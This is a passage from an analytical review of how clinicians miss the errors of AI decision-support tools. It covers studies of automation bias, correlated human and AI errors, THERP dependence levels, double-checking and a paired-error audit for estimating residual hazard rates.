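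van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, seem at first to find the opposite. They picked out 26 cancers on which an AI system and human readers had disagreed. The 15 that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, while the 11 that people missed had a median of 21 mm. When 14 radiologists looked at the films again, they tended to rate the cancers that people had missed as more visible and more suspicious, though the groups were too small to show that these differences were real.

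People sometimes overlook a large cancer that software would mark, and the software sometimes misses a small one that a person would notice. This is good evidence that each can correct some of the other's errors. But the study can't be used to estimate the size of the covariance, because it selected only disagreements. By design, it left out cancers that the AI and every reader missed, which are the cases a double-fault rate counts.

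All of these studies compare separate judgements. They show that the same cases are often hard for both the tool and the clinician, but they don't give m(x), which depends on how clinicians respond to advice they have seen.

### The argument that human and AI errors are uncorrelated

Radpour (2026) argues in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that when an AI system acts as an adviser or a second check, its errors are largely uncorrelated with human lapses of attention. He criticises a laboratory safety benchmark whose developers judged current models unsafe because none recognised more than 70% of hazards. He argues that a model working alongside a person doesn't need to be that accurate, because people miss hazards when they are tired, absorbed in something else or used to cutting corners, and a language model has none of these weaknesses.

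A table in the paper gives an example in which a person detects 80% of hazards and an AI system detects 70%. Both miss 20% × 30% = 6% of hazards, so detection is 14 percentage points higher than with the person alone. If the person is tired and detects only half of the hazards, both miss 15%.

Each figure is a bare product, which means that the table sets the covariance to zero. The same two detection rates allow any joint failure rate from zero to 20%. Suppose that a fifth of the hazards are obscure:

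| Hazards | Share | Person misses | AI misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Obscure | 20% | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 30% | 10% |

The person still detects 80% of hazards and the AI 70%, but together they miss 10% instead of 6%. If the AI were especially good at obscure hazards, missing 10% of them and 35% of the ordinary ones, together they would miss 4%. Radpour's table contains no evidence favoring 6% over 10% or 4%.

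His argument works for some human errors. If tiredness makes a person miss more hazards of every kind at night, and the AI performs equally well at all hours, tiredness adds nothing to the covariance. The product would be right if all human errors were like that. But Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* shows that variation in operating conditions can also produce common failures. If the night shift receives sicker patients with less complete records, the AI may do worse at night too.

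The argument is weaker for errors that come from the case itself, because the clinician and the tool can fail on the same case for different reasons. A doctor may miss a rare disease because she has never seen it, and a model may miss the same disease because few of its training texts mention it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) make a similar distinction for programs in *Modelling software design diversity*. Teams may work differently and produce different code, but safety depends on whether the programs fail on different inputs.

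Language models and clinicians may also make mistakes for similar reasons. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) point out that language models learn from text written by people. The models may therefore absorb the same mental shortcuts that mislead clinicians. Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to measure how much a model's errors overlap with clinicians' errors on their own cases before adopting it.

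Radpour accepts part of this. He describes correlated errors as the most dangerous kind, gives uncritical deference to the AI as an example, and wants benchmarks to measure error correlation. He is also right that a model's accuracy alone can't show whether a person is safer with it. But his table assumes that the person acts on every hazard the AI flags, and it describes a system that only raises alarms. A tool that recommends treatment can also create hazards, which detection rates for existing hazards don't cover.

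### Why a second AI model may add little

A hospital might have a second model check the first one's advice before the clinician sees it. Even if each model is wrong in 4% of cases, the second may let through more than 4% of the first one's errors, because the same cases can be hard for both.

Eckhardt and Lee's result shows why that is optimistic. The tool gives 400 pieces of hazardous advice in 10,000 decisions, 80 in easy cases and 320 in hard ones. A second model with the same error rates would also fail on about 1% of the 80 and 16% of the 320, or 52 in all. That is 13% of the first model's errors, over three times the 4% expected if the two models failed independently. Nearly all of the 52 are in hard cases, where clinicians miss 40%, so about 21 would get through. The second model is still useful, since 132 would get through without it, but only about five would if the errors were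 independent.

Real models' errors may overlap even more, because many models learn from similar material. Zöller and colleagues found that language models agreed with one another more than with physicians, and that the difference was particularly large when both answers were wrong. When two models give the same wrong answer, comparing them does not reveal the error, and a clinician may take their agreement as confirmation.

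In the Polish study, Doctorina got the main diagnosis wrong in 27 of the 150 cases. Kimi K3, a language model from another company, was right in 79% of all cases but in only 12 of those 27 (44%). Both were wrong in 15 cases, whereas about six would be expected if their errors were independent. Nkansah and colleagues also ran Doctorina a second time, and their figures imply that this run was right in 10 of the 27. In this small sample, using another company's model corrected only slightly more of Doctorina's errors than running Doctorina again did.

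At least one of the four other models was right in 19 of the 27 cases, but a clinician would have had to know which model to trust.

A less accurate checker can be the better choice if its errors are less concentrated in the cases that are hard for the tool and the clinician. Suppose a checker misses 10% of the tool's hazardous advice in both easy and hard cases. It looks worse than a second model with a 4% error rate, but it would reduce the 132 accepted errors to about 13, compared with about 21 for the second model.

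## How the tool's advice changes the clinician's judgement

A clinician and a tool would tend to fail on the same cases even if neither saw the other's answer, because some cases are hard for both. When the clinician reviews the tool's advice, automation bias also makes them more likely to accept its errors, and a clinician's error rate measured without the tool doesn't include this effect.

Clinicians and the tool can get the same cases wrong because those cases are hard for both, or because the tool's wrong advice misleads the clinicians. To separate these two effects, researchers need to know how often clinicians working alone make errors on the cases that the tool gets wrong. If that rate is above their usual error rate, the difference is due to shared difficulty. Any further rise when they see the advice is due to the advice.

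*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports an experiment in which physicians' diagnoses matched a wrong AI suggestion in 56.9% of cases when they could see it and in 40.4% when it was hidden. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened without the physicians seeing the suggestion. The difference of 16.5 percentage points may be automation bias, but it could also be chance (p = 0.09). On average the AI helped, since physicians listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with it and 65% without.

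### Cancers that the software failed to mark

Breast screening provides stronger evidence. A British trial found that software marking suspicious areas on mammograms made no significant difference to readers on average, but the trial included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) therefore used films from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. The software had failed on 20 of the 30 cancers, marking only the wrong places on 11 and nothing on nine.

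Twenty readers who saw the films with the software's output recalled 52% of the women with cancer for further tests. This was so low that the researchers asked 19 other readers to examine the same films without the output. The second group recalled 68%.

| Software's output | Cancers | Missed by readers without the output | Missed by readers with the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer marked | 10 | 10% | 19% |
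| Only other places marked | 11 | 34% | 47% |
| Nothing marked | 9 | 54% | 79% |

Both kinds of dependence can be calculated from this table:

```
all 30 cancers, without the output:                    32% missed
the 20 that the software failed on, without it:        43% missed
the same 20, with the output:                          61% missed
```

Readers' unaided error rate was 32%. It rose to 43% on the cancers the software failed on, because those cancers were also harder for readers, and seeing the software's output raised it further to 61%. The software failed on 67% of the cancers, so software and reader both failed on 67% × 61%, or 41%. Using the unaided rate of 32% instead would give 67% × 32% = 21%, about half the true figure.

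Experienced readers who knew where to look judged six of these cancers probably undetectable on the films. Without those six, the three rates are about 27%, 38% and 53%, so the pattern remains.

A more serious weakness is that the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random. Readers who saw the software's output also recalled fewer healthy women (10% against 14%), so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. That reluctance would explain about half of the fall from 68% to 52%, according to the signal detection formula. But the software may have caused the reluctance. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers searched unmarked films less carefully, or dismissed ambiguous signs because the software had not marked them.

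It was reasonable for readers to rely on a lack of marks, because all those with the output had taken part in the earlier trial, where the software left only one or two cancers unmarked in each set of 60 cases. They seem not to have noticed that the new set was different. Of the ten who completed a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful.

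### Which readers the marks helped

The original trial's average result turned out to hide effects in both directions. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed its data, in which 50 readers had each examined the same cases with and without marks. They defined a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without marks, and measured each reader's ability to discriminate as

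**share of cancers recalled − share of healthy women recalled**

A reader who recalls women at random scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The researchers used regression to estimate the chance that a reader of given ability would recall a cancer of given difficulty, with and without marks.

For the 44 less discriminating readers, the software's marks raised the share of easy cancers recalled by 1.6 percentage points. For the six most discriminating readers, the marks lowered the share of difficult cancers recalled by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7), from 40% to about 26%. Without the marks, the other 44 readers recalled 29% of the difficult cancers. The software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easy cancers but only four of the 15 difficult ones.

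Six readers are very few, and Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after seeing the results. They also identified the best readers by their scores without marks. Some of the six had probably done unusually well in that session and would have scored lower in the other session even if the software had no effect. The researchers doubt that this mattered much, because readers' ability scores were not significantly correlated with the share of cancers they recalled.

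If the effect is real, a hospital can't assume that its most skilled clinicians will be the best at catching the tool's errors. They outperform their colleagues mainly on difficult cases, where the tool is most often wrong and its output may mislead them most.

Research on plaque in the neck arteries also suggests that advice does the most harm in ambiguous cases. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, junior physicians with AI help made 33 errors in 800 readings (4.1%) that they had not made without it. Most of these errors were in cases on the boundary between two categories. If the AI also errs more in such cases, automation bias increases the covariance between its errors and the clinicians' misses.

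The 4.1% covers all 800 readings, most of which presumably came with correct advice, so it is not a miss rate. Reassuring results need the same caution. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports that AI rarely turned a clinician's right answer into a wrong one. That is good news for the tool's overall effect, but a tool that is usually right will rarely mislead clinicians, even if they accept most of its errors.

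### A tool that gradually stopped working

In a trial by Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, clinicians only partly adjusted how much they followed an AI tool as it got worse. The 48 participants, whom the paper calls physicians although 18 were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They were told that the AI advising them had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

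Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half the participants classified each recording before seeing the advice, and the accuracy of those first answers did not decline, so the recordings had not become harder.

The last block gives a miss rate directly. Every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so any wrong answer was the AI's answer. The miss rate was 42%, even though participants had a further clue that something was wrong, because the picture on the screen no longer matched the sound.

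Only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when asked directly about changes. Those who judged first became less confident in their own first answers, although the answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

A hospital therefore can't count on clinicians to compensate when an update or a change in patients makes a tool worse. If hazardous advice rose from 10% to 50% of decisions and the miss rate stayed at 42%, the residual rate would rise from 4% to 21%. The trial compressed the decline into 40 recordings. Clinicians who used a failing tool for months would have more time to notice the decline, but also more distractions.

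### Wrong labels that survived contrary evidence

Feedback from patients might correct clinicians' judgement better. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one an invented drug. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

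The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect.

| | Experiment 1: "high" label | Experiment 1: "low" label | Experiment 2: "high" label | Experiment 2: "low" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
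| Physicians' rating of its effectiveness (0 to 100) | 70 | 51 | 68 | 47 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions produced evidence that seemed to support the labels. At these treatment rates, the expected share of patients recovering is

"high" label: 89% × 70% + 11% × 20% = 65%

"low" label: 56% × 70% + 44% × 20% = 48%

A physician who looked only at recoveries would conclude that the AI was right. To find the error, physicians had to compare the "low" patients with the others separately among the treated and the untreated. The 17-point difference is also the harm from the wrong label, since the "low" patients would have recovered as often as the others if physicians had treated them as often.

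The physicians had no medical knowledge of the disease and no other information about the patients, so deferring to the labels was partly reasonable. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that it doesn't explain why the physicians also misjudged the drug after watching 60 outcomes. The effect isn't unique to AI either. Members of the public behaved the same way in an earlier study by the team.

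The concern for a residual rate is that a clinician who accepts a wrong classification may make the same mistake with every patient who receives it. A hundred such decisions therefore don't provide a hundred separate chances to notice the error.

### When the model follows the clinician

The clinician can also influence the tool. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases each and a version of GPT-4 set up to work with them. Some physicians consulted the model from the start. Others first wrote their own answers using ordinary references, then pasted them into the model along with the case. The model had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's input.

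The researchers examined 58 cases. The model answered second in half of them and first in the other half. When it answered second, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When it answered first, its list included all three diagnoses that a physician had written for the same case in only 3%. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% when it answered second and 24% when it answered first. The analysis was unplanned and the sample small, but the gap in diagnoses is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

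The 48% includes correct diagnoses as well as wrong ones, so it isn't an error rate, but it does mean that a hazardous-advice rate measured on the model alone may not apply once clinicians type in their own opinions. Suppose a physician is wrong in 10% of cases. If the model, without the physician's answer, would make the same mistake in a tenth of those, both are wrong in the same way in 1% of all cases. If adding the physician's answer to the prompt raises that tenth to a half, the figure becomes 5%. The model's average accuracy might hardly change, because it would also repeat the physician's correct answers, but more of its errors would match the physician's own, which the physician is least likely to catch. Similarly, the first Kenyan study found that the tool endorsed wrong treatments clinicians had already written down.

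*Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) describes a recent paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* which argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of cancelling out. This could happen if clinicians copy the chatbot's errors, but it isn't inevitable. Among physicians in the GPT-4 trial who answered before seeing the model's response, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physicians saw it and fell in 12.

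### Whether clinicians should judge first

The usual argument for having clinicians judge a case before seeing the tool's advice is that they can then compare the advice with their own answer, whereas clinicians who see the advice first may never think of an alternative. Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to record the clinician's judgement in every case before revealing the model's.

The heart-sound trial tested whether it helps to make a judgement before seeing the advice, and found no benefit. In the last block, participants who had judged first accepted 48% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 35% of those who saw the advice first. With 24 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance, but it favours seeing the advice first.

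Everett and colleagues' results also seem to favour showing physicians the AI's answer first. Overall scores were similar (85% with the AI first and 82% with it second), but physicians who saw its answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. We can infer little about misses from these scores, because the model scored close to 90% on its own. Anything that led physicians to follow it more would probably have raised their scores, even if they also accepted more of its errors.

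In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear and then saw the AI's answer. The two disagreed in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and clinicians switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these (79%). The AI was right in 379 of the 395, so the high rate of switching need not mean blind deference. Clinicians accepted 16 wrong recommendations that contradicted their first diagnosis and rejected at least 33 others, so their miss rate for such recommendations was at most 33%. No group saw the AI's answer first, so the study can't show whether diagnosing first helped.

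On this evidence, having clinicians judge a case before they see the AI's answer probably does little if the same clinician then resolves any disagreement alone. Sending disagreements to an independent second clinician, as Amoei and colleagues propose, seems more promising. In the last block of the heart-sound trial, every correct first answer contradicted the AI, so all of those cases would have gone to the second clinician. The AI's error would have gone unreviewed only where the first clinician had made the same mistake unaided.

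This has the clinician and the model assess each case separately, instead of having the clinician review the model's advice. It works only if the model isn't given the clinician's answer either. It also adds work, since 38% of assessments in the ear study would have needed a second clinician.

### Why misses may rise as errors become rare

In the sepsis simulation, the recommendation was wrong for every third patient, which gives a clinician good reason to check every recommendation. But at the tool's measured error rate of about 2%, checking rarely finds a mistake. Schlicker and colleagues note that spotting a malfunction takes sustained vigilance, especially when the system has worked flawlessly until then. Film readers told Alberdi and colleagues informally that they may adjust to the number of cancers and computer misses they expect.

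According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues began their mammogram experiment with ten correct AI suggestions to establish the AI's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. So even their readers saw frequent errors.

What people expect of an AI can change how often they miss its errors, even when the errors stay the same. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which people classified samples of dark and light cells with help from an AI. On the type of sample where the AI gave wrong advice, people made errors 29% of the time if they knew nothing about its accuracy, 20% if they were told it was 80% correct, and 13% if they were told it was 20% wrong. The last two groups received the same information in different words. The task was a simple visual one, so the figures themselves don't carry over to clinicians.

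Signal detection theory explains why even an attentive clinician might miss more when errors are rare. The best policy is to reject advice when

**(chance of this impression if the advice is hazardous) / (chance of it if the advice is safe) > (odds that advice is safe) × (cost of a needless rejection / cost of a miss)**

In the sepsis simulation, the odds were 2 to 1 that a piece of advice was safe. If the doctors were following this policy, their rejection rates imply that they treated a miss as about 2.7 times as bad as a needless rejection. When only 1.9% of advice is unsafe, the odds are 52 to 1, so a suspicious impression is much more likely to be a false alarm. The table shows what doctors with the same ability (*d′* = 1.5) would do.

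| Hazardous advice | Cost of a miss, compared with a needless rejection | Safe advice rejected | Hazardous advice missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 2.7 times | 29% | 17% |
| 1.9% | 2.7 times | 0.3% | 89% |
| 1.9% | 50 times | 22% | 23% |

Real doctors don't do this calculation and would probably adjust much less than the second row implies. They may also take a dangerous dose more seriously on the ward than they did in a simulation. If they don't, the theory predicts a higher miss rate on the ward, even if they are neither lazy nor inattentive.

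This matters whenever a developer improves a tool. Suppose an update cuts hazardous advice from 10% of decisions to 1%, and clinicians who now see few errors miss 40% of them instead of 10%:

```
before the update:   10% × 10% = 1.0%
after the update:     1% × 40% = 0.4%
```

The updated tool makes a tenth as many errors, but the residual rate falls by only 60%, from 1% to 0.4%. An analyst who kept the old miss rate would estimate 0.1%, a quarter of the true figure. A smaller improvement in the tool could even increase the residual rate. If hazardous advice fell only to 5% and the miss rate rose to 25%, the residual rate would be 1.25%.

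### A model of how accurate a nursing tool must be

Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, tries to work out how accurate a tool has to be if nurses rely on it more as it improves. The model has two equations:

**reliance = 0.471 + 0.201*A* − 0.20*E* + 0.20*C* + 0.10*AE* + 0.10*AC***

**error rate = reliance × (1 − *A*)**

*A* is the tool's accuracy from 0 to 1, *E* is the nurse's experience in years divided by ten, and *C* is the complexity of the task (0, 0.5 or 1). For a new nurse doing a complex task with a tool that is 70% accurate, reliance is 0.471 + 0.141 + 0.20 + 0.07 = 0.88. The error rate is 0.88 × 0.30, or 26%.

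Working backwards from a target error rate gives the accuracy required:

| Nurse and task | Errors below 5% | Below 10% | Below 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience, complex task | 94.9% | 89.4% | 77.9% |
| Ten years' experience, simple task | 90.9% | 80.6% | 53.9% |

These figures are less precise than they look. Tajima fitted only the first two coefficients to data, from three experiments in which 3,502 online workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. Tajima chose the other four on theoretical grounds, including the assumption that experience reduces reliance. The paper presents the thresholds as illustrations, not standards for nursing.

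For new nurses with complex tasks, the model also adds little to simple arithmetic. Their reliance is about 94% when the tool is 89.4% accurate, so they accept nearly all of its advice. If they accepted all of it, the tool would have to be 90% accurate for a 10% error rate.

Tajima also tested a version of the model that includes nurses' own mistakes when they overrule the tool. In this version, an experienced nurse with a simple task would overrule even a perfect tool 43% of the time. If the nurse is right in 80% of cases when working alone, that leaves an error rate of 43% × 20%, or 8.6%, which no improvement to the tool could remove.

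The main problem with the second equation is that it uses a general acceptance rate, measured over right and wrong advice together, as the miss rate. When Tajima halved the rate at which new nurses follow wrong advice on complex tasks, the accuracy needed to keep errors below 20% fell from 77.9% to 51.6%. The required accuracy therefore depends heavily on the miss rate, which nobody has measured for these nurses.

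## Calculating with dependence and uncertainty

Most analysts have a hazardous-advice rate for their tool but no miss rate measured on the tool's own errors. If they have no data on misses, they can only set limits on the residual rate. If they have both rates for each type of case, they can calculate much of the dependence directly. If their data fall between these extremes, they need a formula and a judgement about how strongly the tool's errors and clinicians' misses are linked.

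### Upper and lower bounds

The residual rate is zero if clinicians reject all hazardous advice and equals the full hazardous-advice rate if they accept all of it. Without any information about misses, the sepsis tool's residual rate could therefore be anything from 0 to 1.92%. A hospital that could tolerate 1.92% would not need to know the miss rate.

A miss rate borrowed from other cases may not narrow this range. Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, give the limits on how often two events with chances *A* and *B* can occur together:

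**smallest overlap = *A* + *B* − 100%, or zero if that is negative**

**largest overlap = the smaller of *A* and *B***

Suppose researchers plant errors evenly across all kinds of cases and clinicians miss 8% of them. The tool gives hazardous advice in 1.92% of decisions, and all of these could be among the 8% of cases where clinicians would miss an error. The upper limit on missed hazardous advice is therefore still 1.92% of decisions. The 8% miss rate would lower this limit only if the tool gave hazardous advice in more than 8% of decisions.

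A log of acceptances can raise the lower limit on how often clinicians accept hazardous advice. If 4% of advice is hazardous and clinicians accept 99% of all advice, they reject 1%, so they must accept hazardous advice in at least 3% of decisions.

The same limits apply to the double-fault rate in parallel reading. For physicians and the weakest model in Zöller and colleagues' comparison, they allow a rate between 3% and 49%, and the actual rate was about 34%. For longer calculations, *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) describes methods that work even when the analyst doesn't know how the inputs depend on each other.

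### Calculation by case group

With better data, the analyst can divide cases into groups, multiply the two rates within each group and add up the results. This captures the covariance between groups but not within them. The method needs both rates for every group, though bounds can stand in for a missing rate. In this invented example, the sepsis tool gives 192 pieces of hazardous advice in 10,000 decisions, and nobody has measured how often clinicians miss its errors about fluid.

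| Hazardous advice | Number | Miss rate | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave low blood pressure untreated | 60 | 30% | 18 |
| Maximum vasopressor despite high blood pressure | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| More fluid despite an excess | 42 | unknown | 0 to 42 |
| Total | 192 | | 27 to 69 |

The residual rate is between 0.27% and 0.69%, a much narrower range than 0% to 1.92%. All the remaining uncertainty is about fluid, so the next experiment should plant errors there.

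The groups have to be based on facts available before the tool gives its advice, such as the patient's blood pressure. If an analyst called cases "hard" because the tool got them wrong, the tool's error rate would be high in that group by definition. Very small groups also give imprecise miss rates. If the simulation's 76 hazardous trials were spread evenly over four scenarios, each would have 19, and one extra miss would raise a group's miss rate by about five percentage points.

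### Five levels of dependence

Analysts of nuclear plants often have neither rate by group. Many use the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. The analyst starts with *N*, the chance that a person fails at a task considered on its own, and raises it if the previous task failed. The analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence. The last two columns apply the formulas to the sepsis tool, with *N* = 8% and a hazardous-advice rate of 1.92%.

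| Dependence | Chance of failure after a previous failure | Miss rate | Residual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 8% | 0.15% |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) / 20 | 12.6% | 0.24% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) / 7 | 21.1% | 0.41% |
| High | (1 + *N*) / 2 | 54% | 1.04% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1.92% |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five are versions of one formula:

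**chance of failure after a previous failure = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *N***

The degree of dependence, *a*, is 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%, and a check's failure rate cannot fall below it. At low dependence (5%), a check fails at least one time in 20, however careful the checker is.

These values rest on judgement. Swain and Guttmann chose them because the results looked realistic for work in a plant, and they called the values interim. They had rejected a logarithmic scale because it gave implausibly low joint failure rates, and an even division into quarters because it put low dependence much too far from zero dependence. Yang and Park report that analysts have used the values unchanged for more than four decades.

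Yang and Park have begun to estimate *a* from data on students operating a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, *a* ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate comes from only 12 to 16 runs, and every pair in their table had at least one joint failure, so the values are probably too high. The NRC also has newer guidance, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021), and requested public comments on it in its *Research Information Letter Report* (2025).

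Using THERP for a clinician who checks an AI tool is an adaptation of the method. Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to assume more dependence when tasks are close together in time and place, when they serve the same function, and when the people doing them have similar training and status. They also advise choosing the higher level of dependence when in doubt. This guidance does not measure how often a model's errors coincide with a doctor's.

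Studies of people working with AI can supply a rough value if the analyst runs the formula backwards:

***a* = (miss rate when the tool fails − overall error rate) / (1 − overall error rate)**

For Alberdi and colleagues' mammogram readers, these rates were 61% with the software's output and 32% without it, which gives *a* = 29/68, or 43%. For the physicians and the best model in Zöller and colleagues' study, 49% and 70% give 41%. Both values are close to THERP's high dependence level. Neither transfers directly to a sepsis tool, because the mammogram study's cancers were chosen to include many software failures and Zöller and colleagues' study used parallel reading. But they suggest that "low" would be an optimistic default.

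If *N* is the 8% from the sepsis simulation, it already includes any tendency to defer to the screen, because the doctors were looking at hazardous advice. In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, Whaley and Kelly (2012) describe a simpler method derived from THERP and warn against correcting for an influence that other adjustments already cover. For the sepsis tool, the level of dependence should therefore cover only what the simulation left out, mainly that the tool's real errors may be harder to spot than the planted ones.

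THERP can also give impossible answers. In an example from Herberger and Boring, the first event has a 70% chance of happening and the second a 4% chance. The second can therefore happen in at most 5.7% (4/70) of the cases where the first does, but the formula for low dependence gives 8.8%. Such impossible answers can arise only when the first failure is more common than the second, so they could affect a tool that is often wrong but not the sepsis tool.

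The method has no level for negative dependence either. Swain and Guttmann left it out because they thought it rare in nuclear plants. An estimate for a tool whose errors are unusually easy to notice would need such a level, and Herberger and Boring propose a scale that covers both positive and negative dependence.

### Adding a second human check

A hospital might ask a second clinician to check what the first has approved. With the published inputs for the sepsis tool, the first clinician accepts hazardous advice in 154 of every 100,000 decisions. If the second clinician's basic miss rate is also 8%, THERP gives these results:

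| Dependence between the two clinicians | Hazardous treatments left in 100,000 decisions |
|---|---|
| Zero | 12 |
| Low | 19 |
| Moderate | 32 |
| High | 83 |
| Complete | 154 |

Under SPAR-H, the method Whaley and Kelly explain, analysts assign at least moderate dependence to the third error in a series of checks and at least high dependence to the fourth, unless they can justify less. If the tool's error counts as the first, the second clinician's miss is the third. Whaley and Kelly limit the rule to checkers who watch over a colleague's shoulder. They think dependence is likely when the checker and the colleague know and trust each other and the checker has no form to fill in.

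They trace this kind of dependence to a mistaken view of the situation that persists from one action to the next. New information can break the dependence. In one nuclear incident they discuss, operators had failed to notice that coolant was draining away. They would have heard alarms once the pumps began to fail, so the analysis treats their next action as independent. On a ward, a second clinician who hears "the AI suggests this dose and I agree" receives the mistaken view along with the task. Examining the patient first could provide new information.

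Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed nurses giving drugs in a children's hospital. The nurses nearly always made the required double-check, but rarely made it independently. Most checks were "primed", meaning that one nurse shared information that could influence the other. Errors were no less frequent or severe with primed checks than with a single nurse's check, although a double-check took 6.4 minutes on average.

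Designing two checks to be independent doesn't guarantee a benefit. In a randomised simulation trial, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), having two nurses check each medicine separately improved error detection among experienced nurses but not among those early in their careers, and it added about five minutes per set of medicines. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates or harm. Only three of its studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

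Social loafing, also mentioned in the report of the 2026 trial, is the tendency to make less effort when others share a task. THERP's formulas don't account for this because they change only the second person's failure rate. Suppose the first clinician relaxes because a colleague will check, and misses 15% of hazardous advice instead of 8%. If the second clinician then misses 54% of what gets through, the pair misses 8.1%, slightly more than the 8% the first clinician would have missed working alone.

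### Common causes

Engineers use a simpler device for machinery with backups. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause which disables the backup too. For a decision-support tool, β could be the share of hazardous advice that comes from something that also defeats the clinician, such as a wrong body weight in the patient's record. If clinicians miss all of that advice and 8% of the rest, then

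residual rate = hazardous-advice rate × [β + (1 − β) × 8%]

With β = 10%, this is 1.92% × 17.2% = 0.33%. The formula is the same as THERP's, with β in place of *a*. The advantage of β is that reviewers can measure it by checking a sample of the tool's errors and counting those that began with a wrong entry in the record.

A Bayesian network can represent several causes at once. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and a table for each item giving its chances under every combination of its causes. In a small invented network, 10% of patients have incomplete records:

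| | Incomplete record | Complete record |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of hazardous advice | 8% | 1% |
| Chance that the clinician misses it | 40% | 5% |

The residual rate is 10% × 8% × 40% + 90% × 1% × 5% = 0.365%. With one cause, this is the same as the case-group calculation. In an appendix to Swain and Guttmann's handbook, the statistician R. G. Easterling does the same for conditions such as which operator is on duty, and warns that ignoring such variation can lead to underestimates.

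A network can also work backwards from an observation to its likely cause. Here the tool gives hazardous advice in 1.7% of decisions, and incomplete records account for 0.8 percentage points of that. So when the advice is hazardous, there is a 47% chance that the record is incomplete. But a network needs a lot of data. An item with three yes-or-no causes needs eight separate probabilities, and the analyst may have to guess most of them.

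### The paired-error audit

Amoei and colleagues propose an audit to measure error overlap before adoption. Clinicians record a diagnosis and plan without help, and a fixed version of the model receives the same information. Evaluators score both against a standard chosen in advance and place each case in one of four cells. The numbers here are from their worked example of 1,000 cases.

| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong | Total |
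|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 845 | 80 | 925 |
| Model wrong | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Total | 905 | 95 | 1,000 |

The 80 cases are errors the model might help to correct, and the 60 are errors it might introduce. Clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. The observed rate at which both are wrong (the double-fault rate) is 1.5%, or 2.1 times as high.

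Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if the double-fault rate is more than 1.2 times the rate expected from independence, which here gives a limit of about 0.86%. The 95% confidence interval for the double-fault rate of 1.5% runs from 0.9% to 2.5%, so even its lower end is above the limit. When the interval includes the limit, the audit has too few cases to show whether the rate exceeds it, and the hospital must either examine more cases or restrict where it uses the model.

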